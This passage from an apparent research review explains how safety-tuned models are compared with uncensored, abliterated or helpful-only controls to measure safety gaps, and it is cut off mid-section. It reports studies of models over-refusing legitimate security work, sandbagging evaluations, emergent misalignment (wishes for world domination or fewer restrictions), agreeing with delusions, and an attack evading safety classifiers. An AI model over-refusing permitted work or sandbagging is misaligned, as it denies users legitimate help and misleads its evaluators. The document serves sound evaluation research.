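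Safety-tuned models sometimes refuse legitimate security work. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a competition. Three models refused 12.2% of them, a figure that includes vague answers. The models refused 21.8% of requests in which a student claimed authorisation, compared with 11.6% of other requests. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to remove such claims, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

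That study used older models, single messages and no uncensored control, so it does not conflict with the Gemma result. It does show that the lack of refusals found with these models and tasks is not a general rule. The prompt that told the safety-tuned 31B model its work was authorised produced no successes in 150 runs, but it had little chance to help because there were no refusals to overcome.

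Given the gap on ordinary tasks and the lack of refusals, the results do not show that safety training has a security-specific effect. Such an effect could have gone undetected, because the safety-tuned Gemma models succeeded so rarely at any task that they had almost no room to do worse on security tasks than on ordinary ones. *Negative controls*, a review of the method's limits, similarly warns that bias in a control comparison does not necessarily mean the same bias in the main one.

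### The four conditions for blaming safety training

David and Gervais set four conditions for concluding that safety training had a security-specific effect, and required all of them to hold.

| Condition | Result for Gemma 4 31B |
| --- | --- |
| The uncensored model succeeds more often in the paired runs | Met |
| The safety-tuned model refuses or holds back more often, or leaves out more security-specific steps | No refusals or held-back actions |
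| The safety-tuned model fails at necessary security steps, rather than through general trouble with planning or tools | Unclear |
| Ordinary coding tasks show no comparable gap | Failed |

According to the paper, both Gemma pairs fail the last condition. The 31B pair also fails the refusal part of the second condition. The remaining possibility is that the safety-tuned model silently left out security-specific steps, but a model that names the wrong function in an ordinary bug report as well as in a security report is probably just making mistakes.

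The third condition depends on labels for the main reason each run failed, and these labels are unreliable. David and Gervais had two language-model reviewers label 120 Gemma runs without seeing the original labels. The reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of the labels, but one agreed with the original labels only 37% of the time and the other 47%. They agreed much more often on whether a run had succeeded (93%) and on refusals (100%). Claims about how often the models succeeded or refused are therefore better supported than claims about the stage at which a run went wrong.

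Qwen and Llama fail the first condition, because their uncensored versions did no better than the originals. Safety training may still have affected those models' security work, since any damage from removing refusals could have offset the benefit.

In a red-team test of an agent, the fourth condition would require the safety-tuned model to do about as well as the uncensored one on harmless tasks that use the same tools. If it does, and the records show it declining the harmful tasks, testers have good reason to attribute its lower ASR to its safety training.

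### Harness failures that look like safety

In early trials, David and Gervais used a strict harness that accepted only actions in exactly the right format. The safety-tuned 31B model kept listing the same files or sending malformed commands. For the main experiment, they built a more forgiving harness. It put the list of files in the prompt, and if the model still kept requesting the list, the harness opened the first relevant file instead. It also corrected two common formatting errors in how models saved their reports. The tasks and the rules for success stayed the same.

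They then compared the two harnesses on 10 of the security tasks, with five runs of each.

| Harness and model | Runs that failed through tool use | Successes | Grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict, safety-tuned | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.20 |
| Strict, uncensored | 1 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 3.84 |
| Forgiving, safety-tuned | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.36 |
| Forgiving, uncensored | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 4.42 |

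With harmful tasks and the strict harness, a red-teamer would have seen the safety-tuned model make 50 attempts without doing any harm. The uncensored model would have seemed to confirm that the test worked, since only one of its runs failed through tool use. A positive control can't catch this fault because the harness fails only for the model under test. Giving the safety-tuned model a harmless task would expose the problem.

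The forgiving harness eliminated the tool failures, but the safety-tuned model still never succeeded. Its grounding score rose from 0.20 to 3.36, though some of that rise may come from the harness rather than the model, since the harness could open the right file for the model and reading that file earns one of the five points.

Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation for the remaining failures, because a model that scores well on coding and tool-use tests should not fail all 100 of its runs on small coding tasks. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, reports scores of 80.0% for the 31B model and 77.1% for the 26B model on a competitive programming test. Google DeepMind also reports about 86% for both models on a test of tool use in a retail setting. Vals AI's *Gemma 4 31B IT* (2026), an outside evaluation, found that the 31B model solved 54% of a set of real software problems.

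The safety-tuned Gemma models were probably a poor fit for this harness, even in its forgiving form. David and Gervais do not identify the cause, which could be the harness's conversation format or the limits on how much a model could write. The uncensored versions were less affected, which could account for much of their lead on all three sets of tasks.

Even with the forgiving harness, tool use was the recorded cause of failure in 124 of the abliterated Llama model's 150 security runs, compared with 35 of 150 for the safety-tuned original. The abliterated model's grounding score of 0.21 means that most runs never read the right file. As a positive control in a red-team test, this model would have scored close to zero, and a tester who did not read the logs might have concluded that the harmful tasks were impossible or that the uncensored model was the safer of the two.

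The experiment's closest measure to an ASR is the share of runs with an unsafe action. It was 3.3% for the abliterated Llama, 5.3% for the uncensored 26B Gemma, and zero for the uncensored versions of the 31B Gemma and Qwen. Even a model that could barely use its tools sometimes took an unsafe action with them. But none of the tasks was designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models would respond to an attack.

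### Checking ability before comparing safety

Some newer agent tests report performance on legitimate work alongside ASR. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness. Attacks succeeded between 12.6% and 80.9% of the time, while the score for legitimate work never fell below 75.0%. With scores that high, a general inability to use the tools is unlikely to explain the lowest ASRs.

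*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, compares two generations of a model only on combinations of task and harness where both models meet its standards for completeness and capability. For Qwen3.5-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B, 812 combinations qualified. On 310 of them, attacks compromised the older model at least once in four runs and never compromised the newer one, while the reverse happened on five. These are discordant pairs like those in McNemar's test, but both models had already shown that they could do the tasks. The researchers caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

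The safety-tuned Gemma models would have had trouble meeting such an entry condition. They succeeded in none of their 200 ordinary coding runs, so there would have been few if any tasks on which to compare them with their uncensored versions. Testers would have had to fix the harness first. When the models really do differ in ability, the condition also excludes every task that only the stronger model can complete, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

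## Measuring what safeguards hold back: helpful-only models and the safety gap

The uncensored model's score helps evaluators interpret the safety-tuned model's score. It also estimates what people could do with the safety-tuned model if its safeguards failed. Safeguards can fail when people jailbreak the model, retrain it after its developer releases the weights, or steal weights the developer keeps private.

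Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. If $D$ is a score for dangerous capability, then

$$\text{safety gap}=D_{\text{without safeguards}}-D_{\text{with safeguards}}.$$

A gap near zero can mean that the safeguards do nothing, or that the model had no dangerous ability for them to hold back. Readers can tell which only by looking at the two scores themselves.

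### Llama and Qwen with and without safeguards

Dombrowski and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI measured models' knowledge and compliance separately. Ideally, they would have asked models realistic dangerous questions and compared the answers with those of experts, but they knew of no benchmark that did this, and publishing one could help attackers.

To measure knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions relate to dangerous work but are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The software also takes whichever answer letter the model assigns the highest probability, so it records an answer even when the model would have refused.

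For compliance, they wrote 1,111 open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks with the help of a language model. The StrongREJECT judge decided whether each response was a refusal. The score for dangerous capability is the product of the two measures:

$$D=\text{accuracy}\times\text{compliance}.$$

A model that answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with half of the dangerous requests scores 0.40. Claude 3.5 Haiku also rated the quality of the models' answers to 100 trivia questions, but these ratings are not part of $D$.

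The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, all from 2024. Most had two uncensored versions, one fine-tuned to comply and one abliterated. The table gives the biology results, with the safety gaps calculated from the published accuracy and compliance.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, fine-tuned | Compliance, abliterated | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap, abliterated |
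| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 67% | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 85% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 98% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 99% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Llama 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | none | 0.65 | none |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | none | −0.15 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 92% | 0.03 | 0.10 |
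| Qwen 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 99% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 98% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Removing refusals changed biology accuracy by at most two points, except in the smallest Qwen model, which lost six. The original models' safeguards had therefore mostly suppressed answers without reducing the models' knowledge. From the 1B to the 405B Llama model, the gap also grew in the other two subjects, from 0.21 to 0.59 in chemistry and from 0.20 to 0.51 in computer security.

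The safeguards could also fail by accident. After further training on 1,000 conversations chosen for their safe answers, Llama 8B complied with 86% of the biology requests.

### Why the gap widened with size

Larger models contain more knowledge, so more becomes available when they stop refusing. But this explains only part of the pattern in the table.

Among the fine-tuned Llama models, $D$ roughly doubled from 0.33 for the smallest (1B) to 0.68 for the largest (405B). Accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and compliance by a factor of 1.4, so almost half of the growth came from fine-tuning removing refusals more completely in the largest model. If both models had complied with every request, the gap would have been about 0.56 for the 1B model and 0.82 for the 405B model, an increase of about half instead of a doubling.

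In the Qwen family, most of the widening came from better safeguards. Between the 1.5B and 72B models, the gap measured with the abliterated versions rose by 0.55. About 0.33 of that rise came from the original models, because the larger original refused far more often. A widening gap can therefore mean that the underlying model is becoming more dangerous, that its refusals are improving, or both.

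The exceptions show that a low gap doesn't necessarily mean strong safeguards. Llama 70B has a smaller gap than Llama 8B because its safeguards were weaker to begin with. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the requests before fine-tuning, which then made it less accurate and less compliant. A regulator who saw only its gap of −0.15 might mistakenly think it had excellent safeguards.

Guessing distorts the scores too. A program that complied with every request and picked its answers at random would get a $D$ of 0.25. Corrected for guessing, accuracy on the biology questions was about 43% for the 1B Llama model and about 80% for the 405B model. With the same correction, the gap for the fine-tuned models grew from 0.24 to 0.62, a larger relative increase than in the raw scores.

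Multiplying accuracy by compliance also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that $D$ will be too high if the model is less accurate on dangerous ones. $D$ would also be too high if the model could pick the right answer from four options but could not write it without seeing them. The researchers caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and that models built to resist tampering might have given different results.

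The trivia questions revealed damage that the multiple-choice test did not detect. Fine-tuning reduced Llama 8B's quality score from 0.93 to 0.70, although its accuracy in biology did not change. The abliterated version scored 0.92. At 405 billion parameters, fine-tuning lowered the score by only five points.

### The argument for publishing both results

A few months earlier, the same four researchers had argued that developers should test their models both before and after adding safeguards (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* calls the two versions "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation". Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a pre-mitigation version may never have existed. In that case, the developer has to build a helpful-only model for the test.

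A result from before safeguards estimates the worst case, in which an attacker gets full use of the model's abilities. It doesn't show whether the safeguards work. A result from after safeguards shows how the model responds to the attacks that testers tried, but not how much harm would follow if somebody found a better attack. Bowen and colleagues combine the two as follows:

| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
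| --- | --- | --- |
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe now, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind a controlled service if the developer protects the weights | Not safe to release without stronger safeguards |

They illustrated this with four then-current models. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they used the released models' accuracy on WMDP chemistry questions as a lower bound on ability. To measure compliance, they turned those questions into open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe.

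OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, and the other three models complied with 10–15%. With limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, o1 belongs in the bottom left of the table (high accuracy, low compliance) and GPT-4o in the bottom right (high accuracy, high compliance). An accuracy limit of 80% would move GPT-4o to the top right (low accuracy, high compliance). *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), the researchers' summary for general readers, calls the limits arbitrary.

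The difference between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be noise, even with 39 requests. But a difference between 10% and 15% amounts to only two requests.

The researchers' suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe to release with open weights is harder to defend. It relies on a low accuracy score, and they treat such scores as lower bounds, which can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

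Bowen and colleagues argue that testing both versions helps a developer plan, even when one result is enough to argue that the model is safe. A developer can make that argument by showing either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Refusal rates on a weak model still show whether the safeguards are ready for a stronger one, and a capability score shows how carefully the developer must guard a model that refuses.

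### What developers published up to early 2025

Bowen and colleagues found that only OpenAI, for o1, had published detailed results for both versions.

| Developer and model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed set thresholds | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but no refusal rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on weapons, version unclear | Same sentence |
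| Alibaba, Qwen | No | Brief |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

Some of the terms were also vague. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without publishing how often it refused. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", but the models still refused some requests. Any such refusal lowers the capability score and makes the model look less able than it is.

Outside evaluators could not fill the gap because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the UK's AI Safety Institute mostly had access only to versions with safeguards.

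### System cards in 2026

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's recent cards contain the clearest evidence of helpful-only testing. They include an influence-campaign test, in which a model tries to plan and run a simulated covert operation to sway opinion.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports that on this test, the helpful-only version was well below the level needed to run an operation on its own, and the fully trained model refused. That puts Opus 5 in the top left of the table above for influence campaigns. Both results were needed to determine whether the model could run the operation and whether the released version would try.

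Anthropic again used a helpful-only version for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes a helpful-only variant that was more capable at influence campaigns than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. This comparison, in the executive summary, shows how ability changed between models, but measuring the safety gap for Opus 5.5 would also require a score for the released version.

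Anthropic has used helpful-only versions in other dangerous-capability tests. In a late-2025 comparison of company practices, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists them as part of the set-up for Claude Sonnet 4.5's biological-risk tests.

The evidence for OpenAI is less clear. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on jailbreak resistance and capabilities, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has separate sections on capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI may have used a helpful-only model for the capability tests, but this separation doesn't establish that it did, or that the helpful-only and safeguarded versions attempted the same tasks. The Future of Life Institute's comparison does not mention helpful-only versions for GPT-5, but its short table entry may omit part of the test set-up.

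The choice of version matters for OpenAI because its risk thresholds depend on ability, and a refusal during testing would lower a model's measured ability. A model reaches the highest cybersecurity threshold, which OpenAI calls Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that both GPT-6.2 models meet this threshold, and that OpenAI changed when the models refuse after finding them less resistant to jailbreaks. Outsiders need to know how well the safeguards work on models this capable.

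Google has at least one Gemini model without safety training, which its researchers used as a baseline when they tested monitors. It is less certain whether Google uses such models to measure dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro do not mention any such models. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, describes a Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber with looser restrictions for vetted security workers. A product for particular customers shows little about how Google tests its other models.

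### When a helpful-only model scores low

A helpful-only model may fail a dangerous task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring that ability out. Getting a model to perform at its best, called elicitation, can require better prompts, suitable tools or many attempts. Poor elicitation can make a model look far less capable than it is, as when the Gemma agents failed every coding task in an unsuitable harness. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 could not run an influence operation therefore holds for the tools and prompts in that test, and a determined group might do better.

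Harmless tasks are a useful check here too, because Bowen and colleagues' definition requires a pre-mitigation model to be at least about as capable as the released one on topics that neither refuses. A helpful-only version that does worse than the released model on harmless tasks probably also scores too low on dangerous ones. The fine-tuned Llama 8B would fail this check because of its trivia answers, and the abliterated version would pass. The check can't detect a weakness that both versions share, such as poor tools.

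A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This weakens the argument that testers would notice sandbagging, though it doesn't show that Astra does it when nobody pushes it to. thezvi has a similar worry about GPT-6.2, whose results fell slightly on some biology tests.

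To check Claude Opus 4.6 for this problem, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Another Claude model searched the transcripts for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unusually low effort. This kind of check can catch a helpful-only model that still refuses, but it is less likely to catch one that gives a plausible wrong answer and never mentions that it is holding back. It can also miss rare problems if the sample is too small. If 250 of the transcripts had come from the helpful-only version and none had shown a problem, the true rate could still have been about 1%.

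Weak elicitation makes the helpful-only score too low, but the score with safeguards can be too low as well, so the measured safety gap is not a minimum. Suppose testers measure $D$ as 0.60 without safeguards and 0.05 with them, for a gap of 0.55. If better tools would have raised the helpful-only score to 0.80, and a good jailbreak would have raised the safety-tuned score to 0.50, the gap would be only 0.30. Dombrowski and colleagues sent their dangerous requests without any jailbreak, so their gaps measure what the safeguards hold back from people who simply ask.

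### Filters around a deployed model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers. A safety gap measured without these safeguards can't show how well they work. Anthropic ran its agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison, but this result alone doesn't show how often such requests would succeed with the production safeguards in place.

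A filter can shrink the gap between two models without changing either one. In a hypothetical example where both are under attack, a helpful-only model complies with 90% of harmful requests and its safety-tuned partner with 20%, a gap of 70 points. If a filter blocks 95% of harmful answers from either model, harmful answers get through for 4.5% and 1% of requests, and the gap falls to 3.5 points.

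That calculation assumes the filter works equally well against every attack. One automated attack in Zhu and colleagues' study evaded Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time. If the filter missed 92% of harmful answers, about 83% would get through without safety training and 18% with it, so safety training would again provide most of the protection. Developers therefore need to attack the whole product as well as the bare model.

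Some of Anthropic's products differ mainly in this outer layer. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifts the relevant ones in Mythos, which is available only to selected partners. The later versions follow the same pattern. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) makes clear that Mythos 5.1 still has safeguards of its own, so it is not a helpful-only model. Comparing Fable with Mythos on dangerous tasks would measure what the extra restrictions hold back, not the effect of safety training.

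Comparing them on harmless tasks can show whether the restrictions hinder ordinary work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* gives Anthropic's scores for the November 2026 pair on a benchmark of scientific research tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. If the tasks are mostly harmless, the restrictions barely lower performance on them, though the 0.7-point difference could also be noise.

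For an open-weight model, the result for the bare model is more relevant, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters.

### Reasons to withhold some results

The most dangerous details to publish are the tasks and the answers. A set of correct answers about weapons would help an attacker even if no model could produce them, so Dombrowski and colleagues released their dangerous requests without answers. Detailed scores also carry some risk, because they could show an attacker which model is worth stealing and which steps of a plan it can help with.

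Building a helpful-only model creates another risk, since anyone who stole it would have no safeguards to remove. Bowen and colleagues accept this and recommend strict security and limited access. A developer could also delete the model after testing, but then nobody could later use it to check the results or try a better elicitation method.

As a compromise, they propose publishing whether a model crosses a set threshold and giving the full methods and scores to a government body in confidence. They also want government evaluators to have access to the pre-mitigation model. Anthropic already publishes whether its models cross such thresholds. It treats Opus 5.5 as having crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons but not the one for new weapons.

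A threshold result is safer to publish but harder to check. Readers can't tell how far short a model fell, or whether it would have reached the threshold with better tools. Developers could publish more about the quality of the test without revealing anything dangerous, such as the helpful-only version's refusal rate, its scores on harmless tasks next to those of the released model, and the number of attempts it had at each task. Meta's single sentence about Llama 3.1, that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", included none of these details.

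## What else differs between a safety-tuned model and its uncensored control

An uncensored model may know less than its safety-tuned counterpart, follow instructions badly or have picked up new faults. Any of these can change its ASR, so comparing the two models isolates the effect of safety training only if they differ in nothing else.

Let $A_S$ be the ASR of the safety-tuned model and $A_U$ that of its control. Let $A_0$ be the ASR that the safety-tuned model would have if it never refused and nothing else about it changed. Then

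$$A_U-A_S=(A_0-A_S)+(A_U-A_0).$$

Testers want to know $A_0-A_S$, the effect of the refusals. The other term, $A_U-A_0$, is the error from using an imperfect control. If $A_S$ is 10% and $A_0$ is 90%, the refusals account for 80 points. If the control still refuses some requests and $A_U$ is only 60%, the gap is 50 points, an error of −30. Nobody can measure $A_0$ directly, but testers can look for faults in the control and work out whether each one would widen or narrow the gap.

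### Base models that already refuse

A base model is an imperfect control because it may refuse harmful requests even though it has had no training as an assistant. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Base and chat models both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not just refusing at random.

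The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". They expected to miss some refusals from the base models, which can refuse in less standard ways, so they also read the responses as a check. Not all of the remaining 52% of responses complied. LLaMA, for example, sometimes just repeated the instruction.

Part of the explanation may be that recent pre-training data contains refusals written by chatbots. Developers also filter unsafe text out of that data or add synthetic examples. But LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, and the model still refused about half of the harmful requests.

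Newer base models can refuse even more. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 direct harmful requests, the Qwen base model refused 97.5%, LLaMA 47.5% and Ministral 29.5%. If the Qwen model were the positive control on those requests, its ASR could not exceed 2.5%, which is roughly what testers would hope to see from a safety-tuned model. Some researchers also deliberately build safety into pre-training. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), two such methods cut a base model's ASR from 9.89% to 2.92% and 1.01%.

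These rates depend heavily on how testers format the prompt. A follow-up check in the discussion of Kissane and colleagues' results found that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user and the assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of these refusals were statements that it did not understand or could not help. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that 42.4% of the base model Olmo-3-7B's responses to unsafe requests were harmful when it had to begin them with "Okay", but only 0.2% were harmful when a paragraph break came before that word.

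A base model that doesn't refuse may still fail to answer. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive changes to a model, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) read ten responses that each of several models gave to harmful prompts. The base version of Llama 3 1B continued the user's text instead of replying in nine cases and was incoherent in the tenth. The base version of Mistral 7B was incoherent in four of its ten.

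On StrongREJECT, where a higher score means more useful harmful answers, Mistral's base model scored 0.31 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.64. A tester who used the base model as the uncensored control would have found it safer than the tuned model. The researchers think the base model probably scored low because it follows instructions poorly.

### Faults that lower a helpful-only model's score

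Helpful-only training should solve the instruction-following problem, but it can introduce other problems. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, examined five existing models that should refuse few requests. Three were helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The others were Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, and an abliterated Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters.

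The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts, including some from StrongREJECT, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. These refusals lower the control's score, which makes the gap look too small and inflates estimates of the safety-tuned model's willingness. In the earlier worked example, scores under attack of 30% for the safety-tuned model and 60% for the control gave a willingness of 50%, but only if the control never refused. If it had refused a quarter of the requests, its ability would be $0.60/0.75=0.80$, and the safety-tuned model's willingness would be $0.30/0.80$, or 37.5%. The 50% estimate would then overstate the attack's success.

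Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given. This doesn't affect single-message tests, but in a longer conversation the control might take back its answer or stop helping, which would again make the gap too small. A judge that reads the whole conversation might also count a retracted answer as a refusal.

The helpful-only Opus 4.5 also sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. The researchers gave it simple arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and rejected it, while the helpful-only version put the goal ahead of getting the answers right. If a control did this in a test of dangerous capability, testers would underestimate what the safeguards hold back. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about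 as much as their ordinary versions, or less.

### Faults that raise its score

Some helpful-only models have harmful tendencies that go beyond answering harmful requests. When training on one narrow behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas, researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, Jinx's answers included suggestions of dangerous or criminal acts and wishes for world domination. Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The abliterated Qwen was also somewhat misaligned.

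Anti-refusal training may make the control do harmful things that the safety-tuned model would not have done even without its refusals. This may not matter much if a test only asks for harmful text, because the control already complies. It matters more when testers let an agent act and count the harmful things it does without being asked. The gap between the two models would then be too large, and a developer would credit its safety training with preventing behaviour that the anti-refusal training had created.

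OpenAI found a milder case in its helpful-only GPT-4o. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning, and training it on some harmless datasets raised its misalignment to as much as three times the original level. But other controls may not have this fault. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models trained on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code, and found it "far from universal".

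Most of the existing helpful-only models also agreed with users who expressed delusions. In a test of whether a model encourages a user in crisis, this tendency would raise the control's score and make refusal training look more protective than it is. On a task that needs accurate answers, it could lower the control's score, because the control might accept a false premise and build on it.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when the researchers gave them a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) telling them to refuse, even though they could follow other system prompts. Many products rely on a system prompt for part of their safety. If testers give such a prompt to both models, it may help the safety-tuned model refuse but do nothing to the control, so the gap between them will combine the effects of the prompt and the training. Running both models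 without the prompt as well would help separate the two effects.

### Censorship that survives the removal of refusals

Qwen models often refuse questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, or answer them from the party's point of view. The researchers counted both as censorship. The table gives their figures for models that reasoned before answering. The refusal column is the difference between the other two.

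| Model | Censored responses | Party-line answers | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 35B, original | 93.5% | 72.5% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, abliterated | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Jinx 32B | 55.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Abliteration eliminated Qwen's refusals on these questions, but the model gave party-line answers instead. The bias in a comparison therefore depends on what the judge scores. If it scores only refusals, the two models would differ by 21 points and the control would appear uncensored. If it scores frank answers, it would find almost none from either model, and testers might conclude that Qwen knew nothing about the subject. In a test for propaganda, the abliterated version would score 24 points higher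 than the original.

### Whether better training fixes the control

To find the source of these faults, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models on examples of compliance with harmful requests, plus maths problems. These models developed many of the same faults. When the researchers replaced the compliance examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models complied with few harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. The faults therefore probably came from the content of the training data rather than from fine-tuning in general.

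Starting from a base model did not avoid the problem. Some base models trained only on harmless maths examples learned to follow instructions but often refused harmful requests. Training base models not to refuse often caused more misalignment than the same training did in safety-tuned models.

Also training the models on a written description of a consistent helpful-only character reduced misalignment and regret, and made the models more likely to obey a system prompt to refuse. The models still agreed with delusions, and those also trained on synthetic documents about the character sandbagged more. A developer can therefore build a control that is better than existing ones, but must still check for faults that the new training adds.

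### Abliterated models on tasks with nothing to refuse

Abliteration is supposed to remove refusals and leave everything else alone. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this on a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Two original models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, and their abliterated versions read the same briefings on 60 companies listed on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the coming week. Each model made 5,400 predictions, covering 18 weeks with five attempts per company each week, and the originals never refused.

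The abliterated Gemma predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The difference appeared in both falling and rising weeks. None of the models could predict the market, so better judgement doesn't explain the optimism. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence was 0.008 lower in the abliterated Gemma than in the original, and 0.109 higher in the abliterated Qwen.

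An optimistic control might take more risks as an agent, which would exaggerate the gap between the two models in a test that counts reckless actions. Fafuła did not test harmful tasks, so this remains a guess. The study is a draft by a single researcher, with one task in Polish and one supplier of abliterated models. It did not include a model edited in some other way for comparison, so it can't show whether the optimism came from removing refusals or from altering the weights at all.

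*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) did include that comparison, for a different side effect. The researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything. Suppressing refusal made five models better at detecting the insertion. Each model's largest improvement, measured as correct detections minus false alarms, ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo 3.1 32B to 58.2 points in Gemma 3 27B. A random change of the same size mostly brought no improvement. So suppressing refusal can change how a model answers questions unrelated to harm, and at least in this case, the effect did not come just from altering the model.

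### Fine-tuned controls that vary from run to run

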